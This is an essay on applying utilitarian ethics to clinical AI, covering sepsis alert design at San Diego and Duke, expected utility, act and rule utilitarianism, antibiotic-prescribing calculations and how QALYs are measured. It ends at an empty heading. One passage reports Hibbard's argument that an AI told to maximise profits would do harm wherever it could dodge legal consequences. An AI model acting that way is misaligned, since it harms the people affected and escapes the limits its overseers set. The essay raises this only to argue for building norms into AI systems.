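# Utilitarian ethics in the design of AI for clinical decisions

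## What would it mean to design a clinical tool on utilitarian lines?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, to suggest diagnoses and to remind staff of treatments that are due. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act, rule or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The theory is relevant to clinical decision support because designers decide in advance which patients the software will flag, how many false alarms to accept and whose time it will take up.

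### The choices inside a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It affects some 49 million people a year and kills about 11 million, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022 the University of California San Diego switched on a sepsis warning program, COMPOSER, in two of its emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe the program in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Every hour the software reads each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, other illnesses, age and sex from the electronic record. A neural network uses these to estimate the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, expressed as a score.

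The team had to define sepsis before a model could predict it. They required a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score, plus a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics as signs that clinicians had suspected an infection. So the target variable, which the model learns to predict, depends partly on what doctors did for earlier patients. It also doesn't measure whether a patient would benefit from early treatment, which is closer to what a designer who cares about welfare wants to know.

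The team set the alert threshold so that the tool would catch 80% of cases. In their earlier work, about 20% of alerts at this setting were correct. The alert goes to a nurse when the nurse opens the patient's chart, because the team thought an emergency physician, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time, might not open the right chart soon enough. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is under way, or that a doctor will hear about it immediately. The alert then stays off for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer.

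The software logs each answer and each time a nurse closes the chart without answering, which happened with about 6% of alerts. A dashboard tracks whether the incoming data still resemble the training data. If accuracy falls below a preset level, the team retrains the model.

Duke University Hospital chose differently at almost every step when it launched its own program, Sepsis Watch, in 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that earlier alerts had worn out the frontline staff. Duke therefore sent the new alerts to rapid-response nurses elsewhere in the hospital, who telephoned the emergency physicians. The team set the alert threshold based on workload and the share of alerts that would be correct, judging that one nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

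The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US medical regulator, acknowledges that people use the term "clinical decision support" loosely. It can cover anything from a reminder to a documentation template. For ethical purposes, it helps to separate four outputs. A prediction is a number, such as a 20% risk. An alert interrupts someone when that number crosses a threshold, so its designers must decide when an interruption is worthwhile. A recommendation names an action, which requires a judgment about which action is better. An allocation ranks patients against each other for something scarce, as the UK's Transplant Benefit Score does for donor livers. These categories can overlap in practice. Once Duke capped alerts at the number one nurse could handle, its alert system also allocated that nurse's attention.

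### What each part of utilitarianism governs

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a designer can accept some and drop others. Five of them matter most in a clinical tool.

A utilitarian would judge a clinical tool only by its consequences. The accuracy of COMPOSER's model would have no value of its own, and neither would a hospital's record of completing the standard checklist of sepsis treatments. Boussina and colleagues used deaths in hospital as their main outcome, while Duke's trial used checklist completion. A utilitarian could accept checklist completion as a stand-in, but only as long as it makes patients better off, and Sendak and colleagues themselves warn that very early antibiotics may not improve outcomes.

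Welfarism holds that the value of an outcome depends wholly on the well-being of the individuals in it. In a clinical tool, it guides the choice of target variable and outcome measure. Bentham and Mill equated well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain; later utilitarians have proposed the satisfaction of preferences, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Counting deaths is a crude measure on any of these accounts, because a survivor with ruined kidneys counts the same as one who recovers fully. The quality-adjusted life year is one attempt to capture such differences by weighting each year of life by the person's health.

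Utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone a tool affects, so an evaluation has to include all of them. The San Diego study falls well short of this because all 6,217 patients in its analysis had sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the alert's effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. A utilitarian would have to count those patients, along with anyone who waited longer because a nurse was busy with a false alarm.

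Utilitarians sum benefits and harms across people, so enough small harms can outweigh a few large benefits. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, illustrates this with headaches. If enough people have mild ones, a utilitarian holds that curing them all does more good than saving one life. Many people find that hard to accept. In the sepsis case, someone who rejects summing might say that no number of needless blood tests can outweigh a death, and would set the alert threshold very low. A utilitarian thinks that enough needless tests would outweigh a death. The disagreement may be smaller in practice, because nurses who face constant false alarms start to ignore true ones, so a very low threshold can also lead to deaths.

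Maximising, the last of the five, determines what designers compare the tool with. In San Diego, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital after the alert was launched, compared with a modelled estimate of 11.4% without it. The study was not randomised, and even if the alert caused the whole difference, the result shows only an improvement on previous practice. A strict maximiser would ask whether another alert threshold, or more nurses for the same money, would have saved more people. Many utilitarians now prefer a scalar version, in which options are better or worse and no sharp line separates right from wrong. That version seems to suit a hospital better, because the hospital can rank designs without judging all but the best to be wrong.

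Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads the clinical notes when COMPOSER's sepsis score falls in an uncertain middle range. Across 754 emergency visits, the old and new versions both caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, which cut false alarms from about three per true alarm to fewer than one. It takes little ethical theory to prefer the new version, running costs aside, because it reduces false alarms without missing more cases. Raising the alert threshold is harder to judge because it reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so somebody has to decide how bad each of them is.

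### Expected utility

Utilitarians usually handle that question with expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

In a hypothetical case, a patient has a 20% risk of sepsis, and each outcome has an invented utility from 0 to 100. If the patient has sepsis, early treatment has a utility of 80 and late treatment 60. If the patient does not have sepsis, being left alone has a utility of 100 and a needless round of tests 98.

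| | Sepsis (20%) | No sepsis (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 98 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 98 = 94.4 |
| No alert | 60 | 100 | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92.0 |

Alerting has the higher expected utility in this case. If the risk is only 5%, the same utilities give 97.1 for alerting and 98.0 for staying silent, so staying silent is better. A prediction model can supply the probabilities, but the utilities have to come from patients, clinicians or whoever else has the standing to set them.

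The choice with the best expected result does not always produce the best actual result. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that cures 1% of patients and kills the rest. The patient happens to be cured, which is the best possible result, but the doctor still acted recklessly because the treatment's expected value was terrible. By the same reasoning, raising a sensible alert at a 20% risk is still the right call when the alert turns out to be false. Designers can only work with expectations, but hospitals can check afterwards, over thousands of patients, whether the probabilities and utilities were any good.

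### Acts, rules and two levels

Suppose a nurse responds to a COMPOSER alert at 2 p.m. with "no infection suspected". The software then sends no more alerts about that patient for eight hours. At 5 p.m. the patient deteriorates and the risk score rises. Was it right for the tool not to send another alert?

An act utilitarian judges each act by its consequences, and would call the silence wrong if an alert at five would have done more good than harm. A rule utilitarian looks for the rules whose general adoption has the best consequences. If an eight-hour lockout has the best results across all patients, because it keeps nurses from ignoring the alerts, the silence was right on this view, even in this case.

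The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists two standard objections to rule utilitarianism. The first is "rule worship", the objection that it seems perverse to follow a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. The obvious fix is to add an exception, say for patients whose score jumps sharply. But the second objection is that a rule with enough exceptions ends up giving the same recommendations as act utilitarianism. Software limits the number of exceptions somewhat, because each one needs code, testing and data that the record may not contain, and an exception that fires too often brings back the alarm fatigue that the lockout was meant to prevent.

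In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare developed a position that combines the two. On his two-level view, people should normally follow sound general rules (the intuitive level). They should reason directly about consequences (the critical level) when they choose the rules and on the rare occasions when the rules fail. Hare thinks an act is right because of its consequences, whereas a rule utilitarian thinks it is right because it conforms to a rule. For Hare, rules are a way of getting good consequences, so he separates the standard of rightness from the procedure for making decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sinnott-Armstrong compares this distinction to golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Bentham did not expect people to calculate before every moral judgment either.

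The two-level view probably suits clinical software best. The team does the critical thinking when it picks the threshold and the lockout, and again when it reviews the logs. At the bedside the tool follows its rules, and a nurse who can see that a patient is failing calls a doctor whatever the screen shows. On this view, the silence at five was a bad result of a rule that may still be a good one. If the logs show many such cases, the team should shorten the lockout.

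Sidgwick suggested that a small group who were better at calculating utilities might keep the utilitarian method to themselves. Designers come awkwardly close to that if they never tell the nurses what trade-off a threshold contains, though Hare's view doesn't require them to keep it secret.

### Rival theories

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. It includes side constraints, which are limits, such as rights, that nobody may cross merely because doing so would do more good. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for the organs. Five lives outweigh one in a utilitarian sum, but most people think the killing would be monstrous. Some utilitarians accept that it would be right in so unrealistic a case, while others amend the theory to avoid that conclusion. Virtue ethics focuses on character,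 and so on what an honest and compassionate clinician would do. Principlism, the framework most familiar in medicine, rests on four principles: autonomy (respect for patients' own choices), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. No principle always takes priority, so clinicians have to balance them case by case.

### Judging a tool, programming it, and having it reason

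People who call a clinical tool "utilitarian" may mean only that they judge it by its outcomes. COMPOSER fits that description at least in part, because its network contains no ethics and its designers evaluated it mainly by whether patients survived. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a randomised comparison that also measured outcomes. Patients whose care included a sepsis warning spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients.

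A different approach is to build a utility function into the software, which Hibbard (2015) argued for with AI in general in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A utility function can express someone's preferences if they are complete (the person can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C). It can also settle conflicts between rules. A tool cannot follow both "never miss sepsis" and "never give needless antibiotics", but a utility function can specify how much of one to give up for the other.

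But a utility function can represent anyone's preferences, and could score outcomes by hospital revenue. Hibbard similarly argues that an AI told to maximise a company's profits will do harm wherever it can calculate a way around the legal consequences, unless its instructions include social norms. A utility function is utilitarian only if it counts everyone's welfare equally. COMPOSER has no such function, although anyone who picks an 80% detection target makes at least a rough judgement of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

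A few researchers have gone further and written programs that do the moral reasoning themselves. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing. For each possible action, one design from 2004 multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability. It then adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. A 2017 system has both an act version, which forbids any action if a better one exists, and a rule version, which adds up the effects of every action under a rule and forbids the action if the rule does more harm than good. Other designs have no built-in principles and learn by observing how people behave. The sepsis tools do no moral reasoning, and at Duke a physician had to independently confirm each case before the patient went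 onto the treatment list.

Criticisms of utilitarian design often fit only one of these projects. Woodgate and Ajmeri record the complaint that nobody can calculate the utility of every alternative action, which is a serious problem for a program that has to reason morally at the bedside. It hardly matters for a hospital comparing death rates under two sepsis alert thresholds. The more pressing concern there is whether the comparison includes patients who never had sepsis.

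## What do the published utilitarian frameworks propose?

In *Towards A Unified Utilitarian Ethics Framework for Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, Emdad, Ho and colleagues (2023) sought to identify the ethical factors that should shape the design of healthcare AI and to build a utilitarian framework around them. Other researchers have addressed narrower problems, such as antibiotic prescribing and care during a pandemic, and their papers are more useful to a designer.

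### Nine codes at four levels

Emdad and colleagues took their evidence from an existing survey. In the summer of 2020, the US-based Pew Research Center asked people interested in technology whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030. It also invited them to write about their hopes and worries. Emdad and colleagues searched the written answers for "healthcare" and "medical", which left them with 36 respondents and about 700 lines of text.

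Three coders separately labelled the text's ethical themes, then met to justify their choices and draw up a revised list. The team sorted the nine codes common to all three coders into four levels. The numbers in brackets show how often the coder with the highest agreement score used each code.

| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Data access | Privacy (1) |
| Algorithms | Bias (9), justice and solidarity (5), beneficence (4), interpretability (1) |
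| Systems | Accountability (3), reliability (3), risks (3) |
| Policy and organisation | Lack of regulation (12) |

The sorting has some practical value because it separates problems for the people who build the model, such as unrepresentative training data, from problems for the hospital that runs the whole system, such as accountability for a missed alert.

In the finished framework, the codes influence actions, and an action is good if it maximises happiness. Emdad and colleagues favour utilitarianism because users can compare amounts of utility to see clearly which option works better for them. In medicine, they prefer rule utilitarianism to act utilitarianism because evidence-based rules help people decide without predicting or calculating harm. They think AI resembles such rules because developers build it from the records of earlier patients.

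That argument is incomplete because whoever chooses a rule still has to predict its effects, as the San Diego team did when it set its sepsis alert threshold. Training a model on old records also does not make it a good rule, because the model learns what happened to earlier patients, including any unfairness in how doctors treated them, and bias is one of the framework's own nine codes.

The evidence is also thin. Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) describes the survey as nonscientific and opt-in. Pew sent more than 10,000 invitations and received 602 responses, and it says the results represent only the people who replied. The question was about AI in general and mentioned justice, privacy, autonomy and beneficence, so it is unsurprising that some respondents used those words. The 2023 paper calls the 36 respondents AI experts,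 while Emdad (2024), in a summary under the same title, calls them "healthcare domain experts". Pew did invite some people with an interest in digital health, but most of the groups it lists work in technology, policy or academia.

Coder agreement was lower than the paper suggests. The team divided the nine shared codes by the number of codes on each coder's list (12, 15 and 14), which gives agreement of 75%, 60% and 64%. They state that 75% is acceptable and conclude that the coding is consistent, although two of the three figures are below 75%. The measure is also lenient, because two coders can both list "bias" but apply it to entirely different passages.

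The ranking of principles is weakly supported for similar reasons. The paper's abstract lists privacy and interpretability among the most important principles, but each appears only once in the table of codes. Beneficence appears four times in the table, although the text identifies twelve respondents who discussed AI's benefits.

The framework omits autonomy. The word appeared in the team's automated word count, but the coders never coded it, which Emdad and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The omission is awkward for a utilitarian framework because a patient's right to refuse is one of the issues on which utilitarians and their critics most often disagree.

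More seriously, the paper contains no measure of utility and no rule for trade-offs. Suppose a hospital wants to check whether its sepsis alert misses more cases in one ethnic group. It has to link each patient's ethnicity to the alert records, which reduces bias but gives patients somewhat less privacy. The framework includes both concerns but no way to weigh them. Nor could the hospital use it to rank two alert thresholds. Emdad and colleagues leave examples of actions that satisfy the framework to future work. As it stands, the framework is a checklist, and a duty-based ethicist could adopt all nine codes unchanged.

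### Bentham's arithmetic and the antibiotic prescription

Antibiotics suit utilitarian analysis well because a prescription can help one patient and harm strangers. Every use of these drugs speeds up the evolution of resistant microbes. Resistant infections killed more people in 2019 than HIV/AIDS or malaria. Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022), in *Developing moral AI to support decision-making about antimicrobial use*, asked which moral theory should guide software that advises doctors on prescribing.

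They applied Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus" to the decision to start treatment. The calculus is a list of seven things to consider when estimating the pleasure and pain an act will cause. Badea has also worked on applying it to what doctors should disclose to patients.

| Variable | What it asks | Value for starting antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong is the pleasure? | Highly positive, since treatment may save a life |
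| Duration | How long will it last? | Positive |
| Certainty | How likely is it? | Neutral without more information |
| Propinquity | How soon will it come? | Neutral without more information |
| Fecundity | Will more of the same follow? | Not assigned |
| Purity | Will it stay free of the opposite? | Not assigned |
| Extent | How many people does it affect? | Immensely negative, since resistance may affect everyone |

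Bolton and colleagues conclude that an antibiotic prescription is justified only if the patient's gain outweighs the harm to everyone else. They say this could happen only with a "utility monster", an imaginary being who gains far more from an action than all other people combined, and they think such a being is unlikely to exist. Taken literally, this would rule out antibiotics even for a patient dying of sepsis. They clearly don't want that, because they also recommend better prescribing and less inappropriate use.

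Their condition is a sound utilitarian one, but the "extent" row mistakenly weighs one patient's benefit against all the suffering and death caused by resistance. Withholding one prescription would not eliminate resistance. A utilitarian compares the outcomes of prescribing and not prescribing, so the only harm to count is the extra resistance caused by this one course.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a country uses 100 million courses of antibiotics a year, and its people lose 1 million QALYs to resistance. If every course contributes equally, each causes a loss of 0.01 QALYs, or just under four days of healthy life. One patient probably has bacterial pneumonia, and treatment would cut the risk of death from 5% to 1%. If survival is worth 10 QALYs, the expected gain is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 QALYs. Another patient probably has viral bronchitis, which antibiotics barely help.

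| QALYs | Probable pneumonia | Probable viral bronchitis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain to the patient | +0.400 | +0.001 |
| Side effects | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Extra resistance from this course | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Total | +0.388 | −0.011 |

The pneumonia patient's gain of 0.4 QALYs is forty times the 0.01 QALYs that this course adds to the national loss. Any patient's gain would look negligible next to the full loss of a million QALYs. Counting only the loss from one course still gives the doctor a reason to refuse the bronchitis patient. National totals also work if they are used for both gains and losses. If the average course gained its patient just 0.05 QALYs, 100 million courses would gain 5 million QALYs and lose 1 million.

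In *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed* (2016), Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues estimated that resistance costs US society an average of $13 per course of antibiotics, according to the review *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use*. If a health system were willing to pay $50,000 for a QALY, $13 would be worth a little over two hours of healthy life. The true cost is probably higher, because most estimates leave out indirect effects such as extra infections after surgery. But even a cost a hundred times higher would equal only nine or ten days, while the pneumonia patient in the example gains nearly five months.

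The harm also depends on the drug. *Anti-microbial Use in Animals* cites estimates by Kaier and Frank that a single daily dose costs other people about €5 for second-generation cephalosporins, a common family of antibiotics, and €15 for the third generation. Over seven days, that comes to €35 and €105. If both drugs would work, the difference is a good reason for a tool to recommend the older one. A utilitarian calculation may be most useful in practice for this kind of choice, since most patients with pneumonia need some antibiotic and the open question is usually which one.

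These figures are rough. *How externalities impact an evaluation of strategies to prevent antimicrobial resistance* finds few robust and complete estimates. A full calculation would also have to include both the benefits to others, such as infections that treatment stops from spreading, and the difficulty of diagnosing an infection once the patient has taken antibiotics. *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* points out that economists have usually left resistance out of their evaluations of treatments.

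Software complicates the utilitarian calculation because a tool applies the same rule to thousands of patients. Bolton and colleagues note that uniform treatment itself drives antibiotic resistance. If every hospital's software recommends the same drug for pneumonia, each course may do more harm than it would if doctors' prescribing varied. Designers therefore need to check individual prescriptions and also compare resistance across the whole population with and without the tool, which is the comparison a rule utilitarian would start with.

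Bolton and colleagues suggest that AI models could estimate how likely a drug is to work for a patient and how much it would add to resistance. Another model, a mathematical function or an experienced clinician would then combine the two estimates. They propose no utilities for this step, although it is what would make the software utilitarian.

### Does the right theory depend on the decision?

The published article recommends utilitarianism for antibiotic decisions, mainly because resistance can affect so many people. *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making* (2022), an earlier version by the same team, left the choice of ethical theory to developers, regulators and users. Part of the team's case for utilitarianism is ambiguous, because they say it fits the UK General Medical Council's duties for doctors but also cite those duties as an example of duty-based ethics,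 since the duties put patient care first.

Bolton and colleagues expect utilitarianism to suit other decisions that affect people besides the patient, such as the allocation of donor organs. They think duty-based ethics may be more appropriate when a decision affects almost nobody else, as with knee replacement or insulin for type 1 diabetes.

This is reasonable as a rough guide, but few decisions affect only one person. A knee replacement takes up an operating theatre that someone else is waiting for. When a decision does affect only the patient, a utilitarian will want what is best for that patient, and a doctor who follows a duty of care usually will too. The two theories are most likely to lead to different decisions when the patient refuses the option that would do the most good.

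Vearrier and Henderson (2021), in *Utilitarian Principlism as a Framework for Crisis Healthcare Ethics*, argue that the choice of ethical theory should depend on scarcity. They were writing about hospitals during COVID-19, not AI. In ordinary times, they say, autonomy usually takes priority when the four principles of medical ethics conflict, and a doctor's main duty is to the individual patient. They call this "deontological principlism". In a crisis, doctors interpret the same principles with the whole population in mind, which is "utilitarian principlism". The two are ends of a spectrum, and the severity of the crisis determines where a hospital should be on it.

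Vearrier and Henderson illustrate the change with cases based on real ones. A woman with no symptoms demanded a COVID-19 test to calm her anxiety when swabs were scarce. The doctor refused and referred her to a community testing centre. They think the doctor might well have agreed to an equally unnecessary test for Lyme disease, because those tests were not in short supply. In their view, patients in a crisis keep the right to choose, but from fewer options. In another case, a hospital moved a dying woman with liver failure into the children's intensive care unit. She still received intensive care, and the move freed an adult bed for somebody more likely to survive.

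A harder case to defend involves a premature baby who had had a brain haemorrhage and needed regular checks for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can cause brain damage or death. To limit the spread of infection, the hospital replaced an in-person appointment with a remote one and posted the mother a tape measure for the baby's head. Vearrier and Henderson admit that there is little evidence that parents can measure this reliably, and that a wrong measurement could be at least as dangerous as COVID-19. They present this as a risk the hospital tolerated to protect the community. But, as in the antibiotic example, one decision has only a small effect on the wider problem. Cancelling one visit prevents little transmission, and a utilitarian who weighed that against the risk to the baby might well have kept the appointment.

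Utilitarian principlism is only partly utilitarian. Vearrier and Henderson make justice the leading principle in a crisis and want more resources to go to disadvantaged groups, because neutral rules can preserve existing inequalities. A utilitarian would support this only if it raised total welfare. Vearrier and Henderson don't say how many lives, if any, a hospital should give up for a fairer distribution.

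Emdad and colleagues cite Vearrier and Henderson's paper to support their claim that a utilitarian approach to AI is in line with autonomy and the other three principles. The paper provides little support for that claim, because Vearrier and Henderson hold that the utilitarian version of the four principles limits autonomy, and they propose it for emergencies.

A designer could apply the idea of a spectrum by giving a tool separate settings for normal and crisis conditions, but someone would need the authority to switch between them. Under the US Institute of Medicine's model, which Vearrier and Henderson describe, state governments formally declare that crisis standards apply. Software that ranks patients for ventilators could keep its crisis settings locked until the state makes that declaration.

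Küçükuncular (2026), in *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, finds a similar pair of codes in the UK's National Health Service, with need-based rules in routine care and outcome-maximising rules when resources run out. Unlike Vearrier and Henderson, Küçükuncular gives both codes a utilitarian justification, arguing that equal access in normal times builds trust and cooperation, which make people better off in the long run. This "refined" theory requires well-informed people to endorse the rules after open deliberation. It also includes baseline prohibitions that protect rights, which would rule out killing a patient for organs even in an emergency.

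Public endorsement may be hard to get. *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?* describes an experiment on the principles Sweden uses to set healthcare priorities. In the crisis condition, support for cost-effectiveness fell and support for putting need first rose. The shifts were modest and the overall ranking of the principles stayed the same, but people did not become more utilitarian when resources were short. The philosophers Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) think people should. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, they argue that nobody can treat all citizens equally in a pandemic, and that ignoring consequences could lead to a great many deaths.

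*Utilitarianism in Crisis* warns that if a policy reserves ventilators for the patients most likely to recover, doctors who had no say in it will suffer moral injury, meaning lasting distress at having acted against their own values. A utilitarian can count that injury as a harm and may change the policy because of it. The article also objects that such decisions can fail to respect human dignity, which is harder to include in a utilitarian calculation.

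### An unstated leaning in professional guidance

Most guidance on digital medicine doesn't state a moral theory. In *From implicit assumptions to explicit ethics*, Drexler, Richter and colleagues (2026) looked for one in guidance for rheumatology, the branch of medicine that treats arthritis and related diseases. They screened 202 titles and abstracts and selected five documents from the American, European and Asia-Pacific professional societies. Two deal with telemedicine, one with remote care, one with mobile health apps and one with AI. Two of the researchers coded each document for ethical terms, signs of a moral theory and any discussion of trade-offs.

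None of the five documents names a moral theory or defines its ethical terms. The European guidance on apps, for example, lists "user privacy and safety" as a criterion but does not explain what privacy means when an outside company runs the app. Drexler and colleagues noticed, however, that the documents emphasise efficiency, population health and technological progress. They describe this as an implicit utilitarian tilt, because it puts aggregate benefit first and gives little attention to individual rights.

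Drexler and colleagues call the tilt a hypothesis that they cannot verify directly, and they accept that the societies may simply have been practical. Five English-language documents are a small sample, and the societies may have discussed ethics at length but left it out of the published text. Drexler and colleagues add that there is nothing wrong with wanting better health for the population, but they are concerned about societies adopting one theory without telling readers.

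An interest in efficiency is also not enough to make a document utilitarian. One of their examples is a telemedicine programme that expands access overall but excludes older patients who struggle with the technology. They see this as a conflict between utilitarian reasoning and a duty to the vulnerable. But a utilitarian has to count what the excluded patients lose, so guidance that leaves out those losses fails by utilitarian standards as well. A utilitarian also values technological progress only if it makes somebody better off. It may be more accurate to call the five documents optimistic about technology than utilitarian.

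Drexler and colleagues recommend "minimum ethics components" for future guidance. Guidance writers should name the main conflicts of value, explain how they weighed them, assess the effects on vulnerable groups, and give ethicists and patient advocates equal standing with clinicians and engineers. A utilitarian could accept all of this, since it would reveal effects that a sum of benefits and harms might otherwise miss.

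### What a complete framework has to specify

A utilitarian framework needs answers to seven questions to produce a definite recommendation. The answers below are only one possible set for an antibiotic tool.

| Question | A possible answer for an antibiotic tool |
|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts? | The patient, other people now, and people who will need the drugs later |
| Which measure? | QALYs |
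| Compared with what? | What clinicians would prescribe without the tool |
| Over what period? | 30 years |
| How summed? | Added up, with a QALY counting the same whoever gains it |
| Under which constraints? | Patients may refuse; the tool never advises delay in suspected sepsis |
| Who decides? | A committee of clinicians, patients and infection specialists |

Bolton and colleagues give two different answers about whose welfare counts. They want to maximise average happiness among people now alive, but elsewhere in the same article they argue that most of the people who will ever need care have not yet been born, and that justice requires saving effective drugs for them. A tool that followed the first statement would prescribe more freely than one that followed the second.

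The period can matter just as much. In the pneumonia example, extra resistance caused a loss of 0.01 QALYs. If that loss recurred every year for 30 years, it would total 0.3 QALYs and the prescription would still pass, but only by about 0.1. Over 50 years the loss would total 0.5 and the prescription would fail. Resistance may fade when doctors stop using a drug, or new drugs may replace it, so designers have to state what they assume about the future as well as how far ahead they look.

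*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives a worked example of an AI that helps a clinician diagnose cancer, in which the utility of each result depends partly on what the clinician would have decided alone. If the decision would have been the same, the utility is 0. If the AI leads the clinician to a cancer she would have missed, it is 5. If the AI leads her to miss a cancer she would have found, it is −30. To break even on these illustrative figures, the AI has to help her find six cancers she would have missed for each one it causes her to miss.

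The numbers are lopsided partly because of reputation. A rescue brings good publicity, whereas a clinician who missed a cancer after using the AI may be reviewed and reprimanded for deferring to it. A hospital has good reason to care about this. A utilitarian would also count the reprimand as a harm to the clinician, but would give equal weight to the patient who lost a chance of treatment and the patient who gained one. Two designers could therefore agree on the comparison and still disagree about the tool, because one was counting the hospital's interests and the other everyone's.

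Constraints need to be separate from the utilities so that no benefit can outweigh them. If designers instead represent a patient's refusal as a large negative number, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Küçükuncular's baseline of prohibitions works as a constraint in everyday use, even though its justification is utilitarian. Emdad and colleagues would have had to choose between a constraint and a negative utility if they had coded autonomy.

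Bolton and colleagues name regulators, users and developers as the decision-makers, and Drexler and colleagues would add ethicists, patient advocates and social scientists. Many of the people who stand to lose most from antibiotic resistance are children or not yet born, so a committee that wants to count their welfare will have to appoint someone to argue for them.

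## What counts as a good outcome, and how is it measured?

A designer who measures outcomes in QALYs takes a position on what makes a life go well. Utilitarians have never agreed on what welfare consists of, and a clinical tool's advice can depend on which view its designer adopts.

### Pleasure, preferences and health

People sometimes want things that do not feel good, so satisfying their preferences is not the same as giving them pleasure. Hospitals usually measure health, which is narrower than either, because their records contain a lot about it and it is easier to compare between patients. Few philosophers think welfare consists only of health, though health affects nearly every other part of it.

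Suppose an 82-year-old woman has a failing heart valve. Without surgery she will live about three more years in her own home. With surgery she will live about six, but she will be too frail to live alone and will spend them in a nursing home. The figures below are invented.

| What the tool counts | Three years at home | Six years in a nursing home | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (average mood, 0 to 1) | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | Surgery |
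| Health (quality weight, 0 to 1) | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | Surgery |
| Her preferences (equivalent years at home) | 3 | 2 | No surgery |

She thinks six years in the nursing home would be no better than two at home, so a tool that followed her preferences would advise against the operation. Measures of pleasure and health can also support different recommendations. If loneliness lowered her average mood to 0.3, the pleasure total would drop to 1.8 and favour staying at home. Her health score might barely change, because health questionnaires cover pain and mobility more than company.

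A patient's preference may rest on a wrong prediction, since people often underestimate how well they will adapt to a life they dread. Many preference theorists therefore count only informed preferences. Mood has a more practical drawback, because hardly any hospitals record it daily.

### How a QALY is calculated

A QALY calculation needs a quality weight for each state of health. Patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, most often the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible health states, and the newer one has five, which makes 3,125. Researchers then ask members of the public how bad it would be to be in a given state, which most of them are not in.

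In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living ten years in a particular state of health, such as constant moderate pain. The interviewer then varies the length of an alternative life in full health until the person finds the two equally good. A person who thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten in pain gives the state a weight of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

A standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. Full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, so the gamble's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. If the person finds the two options equally good when *p* is 0.8, the state's weight is 0.8.

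The two methods often give different weights for the same state. People who are reluctant to risk their lives accept the gamble only at a high *p*, which raises the weight. In a time trade-off, people who care little about distant years give them up more readily, which lowers it. Some respondents think certain states are worse than death, so weights can be negative.

Once the weights are known, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a patient would live 6 years at a weight of 0.7 with current care, or 10 years at 0.8 with a new treatment.

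- Current care: 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 QALYs
- New treatment: 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 QALYs
- Gain: 8.0 − 4.2 = 3.8 QALYs

Of that gain, 0.6 comes from better health during the six years the patient would have lived anyway, and 3.2 comes from the four extra years. Analysts usually discount later years, which would make the gain somewhat smaller.

The QALY therefore measures health but weights it by preferences, mostly those of people other than the patient. For the woman with the failing valve, the weight for life in a nursing home would come from strangers who may mind it much less than she does.

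### The QALY in British policy

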